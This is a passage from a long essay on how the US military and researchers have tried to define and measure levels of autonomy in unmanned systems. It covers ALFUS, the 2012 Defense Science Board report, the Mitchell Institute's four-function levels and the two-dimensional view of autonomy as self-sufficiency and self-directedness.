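RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, a page on a robotics teaching wiki, first faults ALFUS for providing no commonly agreed way to decompose tasks. This is a little too strong, since Huang and colleagues adopted a method from 4D/RCS, a NIST design for the control systems of unmanned vehicles, and gave several pages of guidelines for it. But they also say that the breakdown depends on how a system is built and that machines with different capabilities may divide the same task differently, so a shared method does not guarantee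 a shared list of subtasks. The page also says that ALFUS has no tools for testing all possible missions, handling metrics that depend on one another, standardizing the scales or combining the metrics into a final level. These complaints are harder to answer, and Huang and colleagues had acknowledged each of them as a difficulty or an open question.

RoboticLab adds that without standard scales, subjective judgment will affect results across robots, users and competing companies. This is probably the most damaging point for a buyer, because a contractor who scores its own vehicle can choose which metrics apply, how finely to divide the mission and what counts as a medium workload, and every choice could be defensible.

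One of the group's aims was to compare machines, but Huang and colleagues concluded that comparisons between programs "might or might not be feasible". A large ground vehicle can cross ditches that would stop a small one, but it is too wide for some bridges that the small one can cross. Huang and colleagues also asked whether a ground vehicle should lose points because it cannot fly. One answer was to compare machines only within categories, such as vehicles of one size, one program or one type of terrain. Narrower categories make comparisons fairer but leave fewer machines to compare, and a government-wide scale is unnecessary for a category that contains only one program.

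### Future Combat Systems and the move to SAE

The Army's Future Combat Systems was the program most likely to use ALFUS. Huang and colleagues explain that the group chose it partly because its engineers needed definitions of autonomy at that stage of the design. The contractors were receptive. According to NIST's record of the May 2004 workshop, Glenn Rolader and Charlie Bishop presented an existing chart of autonomy levels and said that it needed to be easier to measure and test and to cover more. They suggested expressing autonomy as a vector, with separate values for different aspects of the system, instead of a linear scale. They also wanted the levels to account for task complexity and environmental difficulty, as ALFUS did.

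Three years later the program's lead contractor had an autonomy scale with five steps: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous. It measured only the share of the root capabilities that the machine performs. Huang and colleagues included the scale in an appendix as a use case. It fits their framework, since they reserved "level of autonomy" for the human-independence axis and allowed a program to apply each axis on its own. It is also roughly the scale the Pentagon would have had without ALFUS. The engineers may have rated missions and environments elsewhere, but the example the working group published left them out.

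The Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, which removed the largest potential user of the scores. The cancellation may have contributed to the scores going unused, but it was probably not the main cause. The group had stopped concentrating on the scoring tool by December 2007, while the program was still running and its contractors were still attending the workshops. If the program had survived, it might have pushed the group to finish the metrics, or it might have kept using its five steps.

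The partnership also shaped the content of the framework. Huang and colleagues say that their account of missions and environments emphasizes military situations because of the early focus on Future Combat Systems. Many of the worked examples concern ground vehicles, with bridges, ditches, soil types and obstacles per square kilometer. The Mitchell Institute briefing mentions ALFUS only once, when Penney and colleagues dismiss it because it "does not specifically address unmanned aircraft systems". This is accurate in that the 2007 volume has no levels for takeoff, formation flying or weapons release, so an Air Force officer would have had to write them. Unmanned aircraft are still within the scope of ALFUS, which names unmanned aerial vehicles in its definition of an unmanned system, and several contributors came from military aviation laboratories.

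In January 2008, according to Huang, the group joined the engineering society SAE as a committee on performance measures for unmanned systems, called AS4-D. Woody English, who chaired the parent committee, had already contributed to ALFUS. A standards body suited a framework meant to serve every agency, and it could outlast any one weapons program. But NIST published the next edition of the terminology itself, in October 2008.

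The new committee's name suggests a change of subject from autonomy to performance, which the group had been considering. Huang and colleagues proposed in 2007 to generalize the metrics beyond autonomy, and NIST was already developing test arenas for rescue robots with adjustable levels of difficulty. Arenas avoid much of the scoring problem because evaluators can send two robots through the same rubble and see which gets further, without first agreeing on what a level 6 environment is. Saying that the move to SAE ended the scoring work would be guesswork, but the move didn't answer the open questions. In 2012 the Defense Science Board advised the department to stop using levels.

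### Whether buyers wanted one number

ALFUS may have failed because it gave three scores to managers who wanted one. The Army engineers who looked for an alternative started with a single number. *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (Durst, Gray and Trentini, 2011) proposed testing the components of a ground vehicle by themselves, outside any mission or environment, and combining the results into one figure, the "non-contextual autonomous potential". *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level* (Durst, Gray and Trentini, 2013) extended the idea to unmanned systems in general.

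This method avoids most of the labor, because the engineer tests the vehicle once and does not have to break down its missions. It also separates autonomy from success. RoboticLab explains that under this model, a machine that fails its mission completely, but without help, has the same autonomy level as one that succeeds. This is a reasonable definition of autonomy, but it does not help a commander choose which of three vehicles to send to search a valley, because the score does not account for the valley.

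The 2014 paper made the rating depend on the mission again, within three years of the same engineers removing context from it. Its measure, the "mission performance potential", predicts the best performance a system could achieve on a given mission at a given level of autonomy. RoboticLab describes two assumptions behind it: performance can fall as autonomy rises, and the same machine can do well on one mission and badly on another. Durst and colleagues calculated the measure for a drone tracking a target and compared it with field tests of the same drone. The output is still simple, but someone has to calculate it again for each mission.

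Other evidence counts against the idea that buyers insisted on one number. The contractors for Future Combat Systems had asked for a vector of ratings. Penney and colleagues proposed that the Air Force give each aircraft four ratings, for flying, navigating, performing the mission and teaming with other aircraft, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Their example is a "missile truck", an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons for a piloted one. It needs level 3 to 5 for flying and navigating, at least 2 for teaming, and 1 to 3 for the mission, because the human flight lead chooses the weapon and the target. Engineers then report the technology, data and cost that each rating implies. They might point out, for instance, that a level 4 navigation system could be faster to develop than a level 3 one, so a higher level is not necessarily harder to build.

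According to the 2007 volume, the people who would write requirements had asked for an easy way to state how much autonomy they needed and explain it to decision-makers, along with a more technical tool for working with developers and testers. They did not ask for a single figure, and anyone who wanted one could have added up the three scores, as the appendix showed. Four ratings that a pilot and an engineer can agree on in a meeting come closer to the first request than three ratings that rest on hundreds of judgments. There is therefore documented demand for something quick and simple, but the preference for one number is mostly an inference, and a weak one.

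RoboticLab still teaches ALFUS as one of the earliest attempts to quantify autonomy. The Department of Defense (DoD) still faces the difficulties that prompted it. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for developmental testing and evaluation, says that requirements for autonomous behavior are often inconsistent, subjective or untestable, and that the department's models and measures for teams of people and autonomous machines "are not yet comprehensive or mature".

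## The Defense Science Board's case for abandoning levels of autonomy

On March 29, 2010, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, technology and logistics asked the Defense Science Board for a task force to look for "more aggressive application of autonomy" and identify what was holding it back. The resulting report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, advised abandoning levels of autonomy. The task force criticized levels partly because it thought they slowed the adoption of autonomy.

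Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Draper Laboratory led the group. Its ten other members included professors, retired generals, a retired admiral, and employees of Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. The group finished gathering information in October 2011 and submitted its report in June 2012. According to a notice at the front, the contents do not necessarily represent the Defense Department's official position. The report was advisory, so program offices did not have to follow it.

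### Dropping the debate or dropping the levels

The Defense Science Board task force worded its recommendation on levels in two ways. In its main recommendations, it told the department to "abandon the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy". Two pages later, it told the department to "abandon the use of 'levels of autonomy'" and replace them with a new framework. A program office could keep using its existing scale under the first wording but not under the second.

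The narrower wording rests on the task force's complaint that the military services, and even groups within one service, had spent heavily and wastefully on competing definitions. The wider one rests on the claim that levels lead to bad designs. The task force spent most of its effort on the second claim, so it probably meant the wider wording. But in slides about the study, the Defense Science Board used a version closer to the narrower one, "Abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". In the memo forwarding the report, dated July 19, 2012, the Board's chairman asked the department only to "embrace" the new framework and did not mention that it was meant to replace anything.

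### What the task force held against levels

The Defense Science Board's case for abandoning levels of autonomy has four parts. Planners who think in levels focus on the machine and neglect the people who work with it. A system performs many functions at once, and these can be at different levels. Planners mistook Sheridan's descriptions of human-computer interaction for engineering milestones. The resulting designs were brittle, working in the situations their designers expected but failing in others, so the services needed extra people to run them.

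The criticism that levels draw attention to the machine fits the Pentagon's own chart, where no label after the first mentions a person. It fits the 1978 list poorly, since most of the steps there describe what the human does or learns as well as what the computer does. The task force was concerned with how program managers behave once they have a scale. A manager whose goal for the year is to move from level 3 to level 4 has a reason to fund onboard software, but not the screen that shows an operator what the software is doing. The Defense Science Board argued that neglecting interfaces in this way makes operators trust the machine less. This account of incentives is believable, but it rests on the observations of experienced people, because the task force did not compare programs that planned by levels with programs that did not.

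The argument from simultaneous functions is better, and it doesn't require a survey of programs. In a single minute of flight, a surveillance drone's functions may operate at several levels of the 1978 list. The autopilot holds altitude without asking anyone, which is about level 7. Software suggests the next waypoint, which the pilot may ignore, at level 3. A sensor operator steers the camera by hand, at level 1. The average, 3.7, describes none of these functions. Ten minutes later the pilot may be landing the aircraft manually, and all the levels will have changed.

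This argument defeats the idea that engineers can design a class of vehicles "to operate at a specific level for the entire mission", but not the use of levels for single functions. When the Defense Science Board wrote that a system can be "in more than one discrete level simultaneously", it assumed that each function has a level. The argument leads to a table with a row for each function, a column for each phase of the mission and a level in every cell. Parasuraman and his co-authors had taken a step toward such a table in 2000 by rating four stages of a task separately.

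The task force held that Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing the state of the interaction at a given moment in a mission. It traced this to work for NASA, though the 1978 list comes from a study of undersea machines. Planners then turned the levels into a roadmap on which each step was supposed to be harder to build than the one below. But a higher level is not always harder to build. At level 5 the machine waits for the human's approval, while at level 6 it acts unless the human stops it. That may be a one-line change in the software, however grave its consequences. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how the machine reports to the human. Neither change needs a research program, so a date for each level means little.

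The task force was therefore right that planners had misused the list, and Sheridan's own surprise at its reception supports this. But this misuse is a reason to correct how planners use the levels rather than to abandon them. The report does not object to a designer using the levels to describe one decision at one moment, as the task force thought Sheridan intended.

Of the four claims, the one about brittle designs and extra manpower matters most to a buyer and has the least support. The extra manpower was real, but the Defense Science Board gave several other explanations for it in the same report. The wars had pushed unmanned systems into the field with too little support and training, and many units first learned to use them in combat. The fielded autonomy had also bypassed the formal test process. If a system skips much of the normal path from requirement to test, levels in a planning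 document have less chance to shape it.

The task force linked deaths from friendly fire to more autonomous platforms, citing, among other work, a study of the Patriot air-defense system after the second Gulf War. The Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, well before the Pentagon published its chart of autonomous control levels. Patriot may well show what happens when designers pay too little attention to the operator, but it cannot show that levels of autonomy were the cause.

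The task force also worried that labeling the top level "fully autonomous" would make commanders fear a machine that nobody controls. It answered that no such systems exist, just as "there are no fully autonomous soldiers, sailors, airmen or Marines". The comparison is apt, but it uses "autonomous" in a different sense from the Pentagon's chart, which ranked aircraft mostly by what they could do without help. A soldier on patrol lacks full autonomy because he acts under orders, though he may need no help carrying them out. Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods made the difference between the two senses explicit a year later.

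### A continuum still has one dimension

After dismissing discrete levels, the Defense Science Board task force described autonomy as "a continuum from complete human control of all decisions" to situations in which the computer handles many functions and the operator only supervises at a high level.

A continuum of this kind is still one-dimensional, like a scale from 0 to 10 that allows values such as 3.7 and 3.71. It removes the gaps between levels but keeps the main assumption of an ordinal scale, that any two degrees of autonomy can be ranked.

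The next sentence in the report is in tension with this, because it describes people delegating some functions while keeping others. Suppose a drone has three functions: flying, pointing the camera and choosing targets. If either a person or the computer can perform each one, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible arrangements. Six of them lie between complete human control and complete delegation. In one, the drone flies itself while people do the rest. In another, it chooses its own targets while people fly it and point the camera. Both delegate one function in three, so a simple count puts them at the same point on the line, but commanders would not treat them as equivalent. The task force did not say how to place such arrangements.

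The task force's definition of autonomy makes the difficulty worse. It counts any capability that people delegate to the machine as autonomous, and the task force traced the engineering use of the term to the spinning-ball governor that regulated steam engines. Each function is therefore either autonomous or not. The only way to get a continuum is to count the autonomous functions, with or without weights, and this method had already caused much trouble in ALFUS.

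The task force is best read as rejecting discrete levels for a whole vehicle over a whole mission, but not the idea that autonomy varies along a single dimension. Its language throughout fits this reading. For example, it wanted the department to use "increased autonomy", which assumes that autonomy comes in degrees. The claim that autonomy is not one-dimensional came in the 2013 article.

### Three views of a design

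The Defense Science Board's replacement framework has three views, and a designer should examine a system from each. The task force presented the framework as a candidate for the department to refine.

The first, the cognitive echelon view, sorts the work by who does it. A vehicle or sensor operator controls movement, sensors and communications and monitors the machine's condition. A section or team leader plans and revises missions and coordinates several vehicles. A mission commander judges the overall situation and decides what to do when plans fail. Software can do some of the work at any echelon, but the task force found that designers had put most of it at the lowest. At the top, staffs were still matching dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand. Just 12 aircraft can be assigned to 12 targets, one to each, in 12! = 479,001,600 ways, even before choosing sensors or weapons.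 Planning software would help a great deal with this matching, but levels of autonomy that rate the aircraft would not reflect it, because the software runs on a staff officer's computer.

The mission timeline view divides a mission into initiation, implementation and termination. Before takeoff, software can plan routes and fallback plans, and people can set limits on what it may decide. During implementation, it can follow waypoints and watch for signs that the plan no longer fits. At the end, it can sort the data it collected, fly home and land. Initiative shifts between people and computers throughout the mission, so a division of work that suits one phase may be wrong for the next.

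In its last view, on trade-offs, the task force compared capability to a balloon that autonomy inflates and that any of five trade-offs can pop. The five trade-offs are paraphrased here.

| Trade-off | What the designer balances | What can go wrong | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Best results in expected situations against resilience in unexpected ones | The system becomes brittle | Surprising breakdowns; more staff or training than promised |
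| Plans | Efficiency in following a plan against thoroughness in checking it | The system keeps to a plan that no longer fits | Missed early signs of trouble; hasty replanning |
| Impact | Concentrating decisions in one unit against distributing them | Coordination becomes expensive | Micromanaged vehicles; too much or too little trust in them |
| Perspectives | A close view of one place against a view of the whole battlefield | Too much data and slower decisions | Difficulty in spotting important events and changes |
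| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | Cooperation breaks down | Failures put down to human error; units shifting blame |

(The report's own short list swaps the descriptions of impact and perspectives. The table above follows its fuller discussion.)

A route planner illustrates the fitness trade-off. Suppose it finds the path with the least exposure to every enemy radar on its map. That path probably runs close to the edge of several radars' range, because the shortest safe route lies there. If the enemy has moved one radar since morning, the optimal route may be the worst one available. A route that kept more distance and left a reserve of fuel would have scored lower on the original map but still worked after the radar moved.

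The framework produces no rating, so it cannot show that one aircraft is more autonomous than another, and a manager cannot set a date for reaching a given rating. The Defense Science Board listed "a formal measure of brittleness" among the things designers would need in order to balance fitness, so even the first trade-off was a matter of judgment. Applying the framework is still laborious, because three echelons and three phases make nine combinations, each with several functions to allocate and five trade-offs to consider. ALFUS required a similar amount of work but produced a score.

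Without levels of autonomy, program managers lose the shared shorthand they wanted. The task force would presumably have replied that this shorthand had misled them. The task force's framework also still depends on function allocation, because the designer decides which functions go to the human and which to the computer. Matthew Johnson, whose earlier papers the task force cited, rejects function allocation as the starting point for design.

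### The Predator as a test case

The Defense Science Board promised a detailed example from the use of Predator drones in its executive summary. Chapter 3 gives several figures, scattered across three of the five trade-offs, rather than one worked case. Together, the figures make a useful example.

In its discussion of fitness, the task force described how commanders' demands on unmanned aircraft grew. The original concept was about 20 orbits, or standing patrols, for reconnaissance and target-finding. Demand rose to 85 orbits, around the clock. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support one combat air patrol. If an orbit and a combat air patrol are the same thing, 20 orbits would need 3,400 people at that rate and 85 would need 14,450.

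For the perspectives trade-off, the task force noted that the growing volume of Predator data had required 30 percent more analysts, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. For responsibility, it attributed 30 percent of operating costs to takeoff and landing, which people handled at the time, although the aircraft could have done so itself. The wording is loose and may mean only that 30 percent of the costs could have been reduced somewhat. The task force gave no Predator figures for the plans and impact trade-offs.

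The Pentagon's 2002 chart doesn't show these problems. It has no step for automatic landing or for software that picks out the few minutes of video a soldier needs. A manager who followed the chart could have delivered an aircraft two levels higher that still needed the same landing crews and even more analysts. A designer who looked at the same aircraft through the three views would find the landing problem in the first and last phases of the timeline, and the video problem among the people above the vehicle operator. The report's best argument for the framework is that it finds problems the chart misses.

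The figures are weaker evidence of the cause, and the task force cited no other evidence. Orbits grew from 20 to 85 because commanders found them useful and wanted more. The Predator was also flying over the Balkans in the late 1990s, before the Pentagon asked for a metric of autonomy in 2000, so planning by levels cannot explain its original design. It could at most explain why later upgrades focused on other things. The staffing problem also persisted. Ten years later, Penney and colleagues put the crew for one continuous patrol at roughly 200 people, although their count may include jobs that the earlier one left out.

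A second, clearer example involves the small drones that soldiers carry. One soldier flies the aircraft and another watches the raw video. The task force argued that a soldier could instead name a type of object and an area to search, and existing software could plan the flight and send an alert when it found a match. One person could then run several aircraft part-time. If each operator ran three aircraft, a unit would need one person instead of six. The gain comes from changing both soldiers' jobs, and a commander would learn very little about it from the aircraft's level of autonomy.

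### Who wrote it and who briefed them

The 2012 report and the 2013 article on the myths of autonomous systems reach similar conclusions about levels, but not independently. David Woods of Ohio State University was a member of the task force and wrote the article with Bradshaw, Hoffman and Johnson. The report does not list those three as members or briefers, but its bibliography includes two papers on coactive design that they published with others in 2011.

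Woods wrote or co-wrote at least 15 of the entries in that bibliography, including one with Murphy, the co-chair, on laws for responsible robots. Several of the trade-offs resemble the resilience research he was known for, and he may have drafted them, though the report does not identify who wrote which part. The 2013 article is best treated as a further statement by one school of thought. But Murphy, Shields and the other members endorsed the advice, and several of them built weapons for a living and had no stake in that school.

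Greg Zacharias, who briefed the task force for the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, later became the service's chief scientist. Lieutenant General David Deptula briefed the task force on the Air Force's plan for unmanned aircraft up to 2047, and ten years later he co-wrote the Mitchell Institute's paper, which proposed a new set of levels.

### What the Pentagon did with the advice

The Department of Defense adopted part of the framework but mostly ignored the advice to drop levels of autonomy, and it kept using the term.

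The first reactions focused on the call for more autonomy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012), posted the week after the report's release, led with the finding that the department was underusing the technology. It also reassured readers that the Board was not asking for Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. In 2014, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article on the study still called the Predator and its successor, the Reaper, "just a waypoint on the road to fully autonomous systems". This description again treats autonomy as a ladder, with a top level that the task force had said does not exist.

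The clearest official response came in March 2015 from Jon Bornstein, who led the Autonomy Community of Interest, which coordinated the department's autonomy research. In *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, a briefing for industry, Bornstein (2015) presented the Board's definition of autonomy, all three views of its framework, and its advice to separate autonomy software from the vehicle. He added that "neither warfighter nor machine is truly autonomous". Like the chairman's memo, his briefing omitted the advice to abandon levels.

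The rest of the briefing is only partly consistent with the task force's position. As the task force would have wanted, Bornstein divided the research by subject (perception and reasoning, work with humans, teams of machines, testing) rather than by level of autonomy. But he also wrote of "greater levels of autonomous behavior", which implies a ranked scale. Elsewhere he called for a system of people and machines that can adjust "the level of authority and decision-making" as the mission and the performance of each side change. The task force's arguments do not apply to levels in that sense, which are adjustable settings like the "scalable levels" of the department's 2002 roadmap.

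The Board's advice to separate software from the vehicle undermined vehicle-wide levels more than its advice to abandon them, at least in principle. If a squadron can load new autonomy software onto an old airframe, the airframe has no fixed level. Two aircraft of the same model could have different abilities, and a software update could change either one overnight.

Meanwhile, the Department of Defense had to regulate weapons. Its November 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, number 3000.09, did not ban lethal autonomous weapons, but the Board later described it as requiring "a much more rigorous review and approval process" for them, as C4ISRNET (2016) reported. To apply such a rule, officials have to decide which weapons fall under the stricter process, and they can't do that with only a continuum or a list of trade-offs. They need at least two categories of weapon. The 2012 task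 force was thinking about design and did not discuss this use for categories, but it is a fair reason for the department to have kept some.

The Defense Science Board studied autonomy again in 2016 and concluded that it offered substantial operational benefits but also carried potential perils. Selinger (2016), in *Defense Science Board Calls For Faster Adoption Of Autonomy*, reported that the Board wanted the department to field autonomous systems sooner and to start with fairly small projects that would demonstrate their value. By then the argument had shifted to speed of adoption and public acceptance. The language of levels remained in use, however. Ilachinski's 2017 study for CNA described a department that hoped to give its unmanned fleet "higher levels of autonomy".

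The Air Force's chief scientist went furthest towards a different vocabulary. *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) is organised around how proficient a system is, how far people trust it and how flexible it is, rather than around a single scale. It divides flexibility into task, peer and cognitive flexibility, so that a machine might be able to change what it is doing, whom it works with or how it reasons. The chapter on trust keeps a "modified automation taxonomy", which suggests that such schemes were still useful for discussing people and machines. Like the 2012 report, the book states that it does not represent official policy.

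### The Mitchell Institute brings levels back

By 2022 the department officially sorted drones into five groups that had nothing to do with autonomy. Penney and colleagues pointed out that the groups depend mainly on weight, and also on altitude and speed, with limits that follow the rules of civil airspace. The 55-pound ceiling for the second group, for example, is also the Federal Aviation Administration's weight limit for a small drone. So the Pentagon had neither adopted the Board's framework as its common scheme nor settled on a standard set of autonomy levels.

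They responded by proposing a separate level for each of four functions. They started from SAE's levels for cars and did not cite the 2012 report. In their sample profile, an aircraft scores 4 for both flying and navigating, 2 for the mission and 1 for teaming. The names of the levels follow, with descriptions of the human's part taken from a Chinese version of the chart in 國防譯粹 (2022), a journal of Taiwan's defense ministry.

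| Level | Name | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low automation | Heavy involvement, with direct control and supervision |
| 2 | Partial automation | Moderate involvement, with direct control and supervision |
| 3 | Full automation | Moderate involvement, only in special circumstances |
| 4 | Semi-autonomous | Moderate guidance and supervision |
| 5 | Autonomous | Minimal commands and supervision |

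If the translation is faithful, the scale is inconsistent between levels 3 and 4. Penney and colleagues meant higher levels to burden the flight lead less, yet the human steps in only in special circumstances at level 3 and gives moderate guidance, apparently routinely, at level 4. This is likely because levels 1 to 3 measure how much a person has to do when the machine follows fixed rules, while levels 4 and 5 measure how well the machine copes with situations the rules don't cover.

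In their example, a drone intercepting an enemy aircraft plans a stern conversion, a curving turn that brings it in behind the enemy. The enemy turns towards it. At level 3, the new angle exceeds what the programmers allowed for, so the drone flies straight on and becomes a target. At level 4, it starts its turn early, climbs or dives to gain room, or chooses a different attack.

A level 4 system differs from a level 3 system in three ways. It works across a wider range of conditions, it may respond differently to the same input, and it decides for itself the order and manner of its tasks. These traits need not occur together. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position would be level 3 because it responds the same way to the same input, but level 4 because it chooses its own moves without a script. The distinction matters because, as Penney and colleagues note, the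 traditional way of testing a system works only if the same input always produces the same result. That method fails at levels 4 and 5, so for a test engineer the step from level 3 to level 4 is far larger than the others.

The scheme meets some of the 2012 objections. It gives people a place in every level, and its four ratings deal with much of the problem of simultaneous functions. Penney and colleagues also accept that an aircraft's behavior may change over a mission. But each rating can still combine tasks with different levels of autonomy. The mission rating, for example, covers both running the sensors and releasing weapons, so an aircraft that finds and tracks targets unaided but fires only when the pilot consents gets a single number for both. A fifth rating would fix that case, but other pairs of tasks would raise the same problem.

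The two groups disagree most sharply about brittleness. Penney and colleagues treat it as a feature of level 3 that a program fixes by moving up to level 4. The 2012 task force thought that adding autonomy could itself make a system more brittle, because designers tune the new capability to expected situations and commanders then push it to its limits. Both can be right about different machines. A drone with better tactical software will handle the enemy's turn in the example above, but it may still fail in a way nobody anticipated, with a pilot who has stopped watching. The pilot could not learn of that risk from any rating on Penney and colleagues' scale.

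Civil aviation has made a similar compromise. A task force of the aerospace industry association AIA describes autonomous aviation as "a spectrum of capabilities", much like the Board's continuum, but heads the accompanying chart "Levels of Autonomy".

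## Self-sufficiency and self-directedness as two separate dimensions

Ladders and spectrums both treat autonomy as a single quantity. In 2013, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues called this assumption the first of seven myths in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, a response to the Defense Science Board's report. They argued that people use "autonomy" for at least two properties, and that a machine can have a lot of one and little of the other.

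### Two senses of the word

The word "autonomy" combines the Greek for "self" and "law". In one everyday sense, it means self-sufficiency, an entity's ability to take care of itself. French speakers use *autonome* in this sense for a person who can live independently. In the other sense, it means self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as when people call a political district an autonomous region.

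Self-sufficiency and self-directedness do not entail each other. A prisoner who can cook, manage money and look after her health is self-sufficient, but she is not self-directed, because the guards decide when she eats and where she goes. An autonomous region that passes its own laws and runs its own schools is self-directed, but it is not self-sufficient if the national government pays most of its bills. The drone that can replan its route but has orders not to is like the prisoner. The Pentagon's 2002 vocabulary blurred this case.

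Researchers have also used "autonomy" in both senses. Bradshaw and colleagues cite two chapters from a 2002 book on the autonomy of software agents. In one, Sviatoslav Brainov and Henry Hexmoor treated autonomy as a matter of degree, measured by an agent's independence from its physical environment or social group. In the other, Michael Luck and his co-authors wanted an absolute criterion and held that an autonomous agent is one that generates its own goals. Bradshaw and colleagues class the first view as self-directedness and the second as self-sufficiency. The second classification is surprising because a machine that sets its own goals seems to be directing itself, whether or not it can achieve them. An office robot that decided to repaint the corridor but could not hold a brush would be self-directed but not self-sufficient. The two senses are easy to tell apart in the examples of the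 person and the region but harder to apply to a theory of autonomy.

### The four corners of the figure

Bradshaw and colleagues draw a square with self-sufficiency running from low to high along the bottom and self-directedness from low to high up the side. Each corner is labeled with the problem designers are likely to meet there. A military supply truck could fall in any of the four corners.

In the bottom left corner, the truck can do little by itself and people allow it to do little, so a soldier has to steer it by remote control for the whole journey. This corner is labeled "burden", and relieving operators of that burden is a major reason for giving machines autonomous capabilities.

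The top left corner combines high self-directedness with low self-sufficiency, which Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust. For example, a commander might let the truck drive unsupervised through a crowded village when it can follow a clear road but cannot reliably recognize pedestrians.

In the bottom right corner, self-sufficiency is high and self-directedness is low. The truck has driven through hundreds of mock villages without a mistake, but standing orders still require a soldier to steer it through real ones. This is under-reliance, which wastes the truck's ability.

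The top right corner, where the machine is both self-sufficient and self-directed, is labeled "not well understood", though it might seem to be the goal. For example, the truck stops, turns around and takes another road. It may have detected a damaged bridge, but the convoy commander does not know why it turned, what it will do next or when it will arrive. Woods calls this "strong silent automation". Bradshaw and colleagues consider it worse still if the machine cannot respond to human direction when something goes wrong. Coactive design, the method that Johnson and others were developing, is largely an attempt to address the problems in this corner.

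The corner labels describe mistakes that people make, which the axes alone do not. The University of Queensland's *Autonomy* (2020), an online guide to the term, separates a system's autonomy from its users' trust, which also depends on their own disposition and familiarity with the machine. A commander might send a poor drone out alone as a decoy, expecting to lose it. The drone would be in the over-trust corner even though the commander does not over-trust it.

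### Rovers, a thermostat and a Navy SEAL

NASA's early Mars rovers are the main example of under-reliance. NASA did not fully use their capabilities for autonomous action because it feared the high cost of failure and did not fully trust those capabilities. Instead, a large team of engineers micromanaged the vehicles.

Bradshaw and colleagues describe under-reliance as an error, but NASA's caution may have been sensible, since nobody could go to Mars to repair a rover. In a hypothetical case where a rover driving by itself had a 1 percent chance of a fatal accident on each drive, its chance of surviving 100 drives would be about 37 percent. If engineers who checked every drive could cut the risk to 0.1 percent, the chance of survival would be about 90 percent. Close supervision might therefore be the right policy even for a rover that succeeds 99 times in 100, which is highly self-sufficient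 by most standards.

A home thermostat scores high on both axes for its task. It keeps a room at a set temperature without help, and nobody approves each firing of the boiler. Bradshaw and colleagues use it to show that even a simple machine can seem autonomous if its task and setting are narrow enough. The same device would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica, and even at home it works only until it goes out of calibration. The label on the top right corner does not fit the thermostat, because people understand how it works. A thermostat that learned a household's habits and let the house cool for reasons nobody could see would be in the same corner, and the label would fit it.

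People usually think of a US Navy SEAL, a special operations sailor, as highly autonomous at work. But he depends on his team for anything one person cannot do, and the team depends on the wider Navy mission and on other units nearby. This reliance limits his self-sufficiency, whereas orders limit the self-directedness of the Defense Science Board's soldier. The rating also depends on whether one assesses a single SEAL or the team, since one SEAL may be unable to carry a wounded man to safety when the team can do so easily.

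### Two robots that a single scale would misjudge

Two hypothetical hospital robots show what a single scale of autonomy leaves out. Both carry medicine from the pharmacy to the wards at night. In trials without help, robot A completes 98 percent of its deliveries and robot B completes 60 percent. But the hospital requires a porter to approve robot A's route at each of ten junctions, while it lets robot B travel without approval.

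Over a night of 50 deliveries, robot A needs 500 approvals and robot B needs none. Rating autonomy by how rarely people step in would put B far above A. Left alone, however, A would fail about once a night and B about 20 times, so rating autonomy by unaided success would put A above B. Combining the two ratings could make the robots look equal, but the hospital should consider relaxing its rule for A and should supervise or improve B.

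### Where the distinction came from

Bradshaw and several co-authors had already drawn the distinction in a 2004 chapter, "Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction". In adjustable autonomy, a machine's independence can change while it works, and in mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the machine can take the lead. Johnson and his co-authors summarized the chapter's scheme in a 2010 paper that introduced coactive design. Bradshaw called self-sufficiency, roughly what a machine can do, the descriptive dimension of autonomy, and self-directedness, roughly what it may do, the prescriptive dimension. He held that any measurement should apply to a particular task and situation, since a machine may be self-sufficient in one and not in another.

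Johnson and his co-authors also cite Cristiano Castelfranchi, an Italian cognitive scientist, who had made much the same distinction as Bradshaw when he separated "independence" from "autonomy of delegation". Castelfranchi listed eleven respects in which an agent might depend on others, including information, planning, monitoring and skill. For him, any resource or power that an agent needs to perceive and act defines a possible dimension of autonomy.

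The number of dimensions varies from text to text. The 2004 chapter has two basic ones. In the 2010 paper, Johnson and his co-authors plot capability and authority as "orthogonal", meaning that neither determines the other, and add a third axis for how well a machine supports interdependence. They split this axis into how well the machine supports those who depend on it and how well it handles its own dependence on others, which makes four dimensions. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) returned to the two senses, self-sufficiency and self-directedness, but recommended thinking in terms of "multiple task-specific dimensions". They illustrate self-sufficiency with the Roomba, which can vacuum a room without assistance, and self-directedness with the Mars rover, which had little of it.

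The four corners first appeared in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012), which called the top right corner "opaque". By 2013 the claim was that autonomous systems have "at least" two dimensions. This modest claim is the easiest to defend, because defending it only takes examples where one dimension is not enough.

The 2011 article includes such a case, based on the 1978 list. At level 6 of 10, the computer selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it, so a reader might call the machine semi-autonomous. Johnson and colleagues argue that it is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, because it can do all the work of the task, but has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness, because it works entirely under the human's direction and initiative. "No autonomy" is too strong, since a level 6 machine goes ahead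 if the human does nothing. But the example still shows that a reader cannot tell from the number 6 how competent the machine is or how much freedom it has.

### Whether self-directedness belongs to the machine

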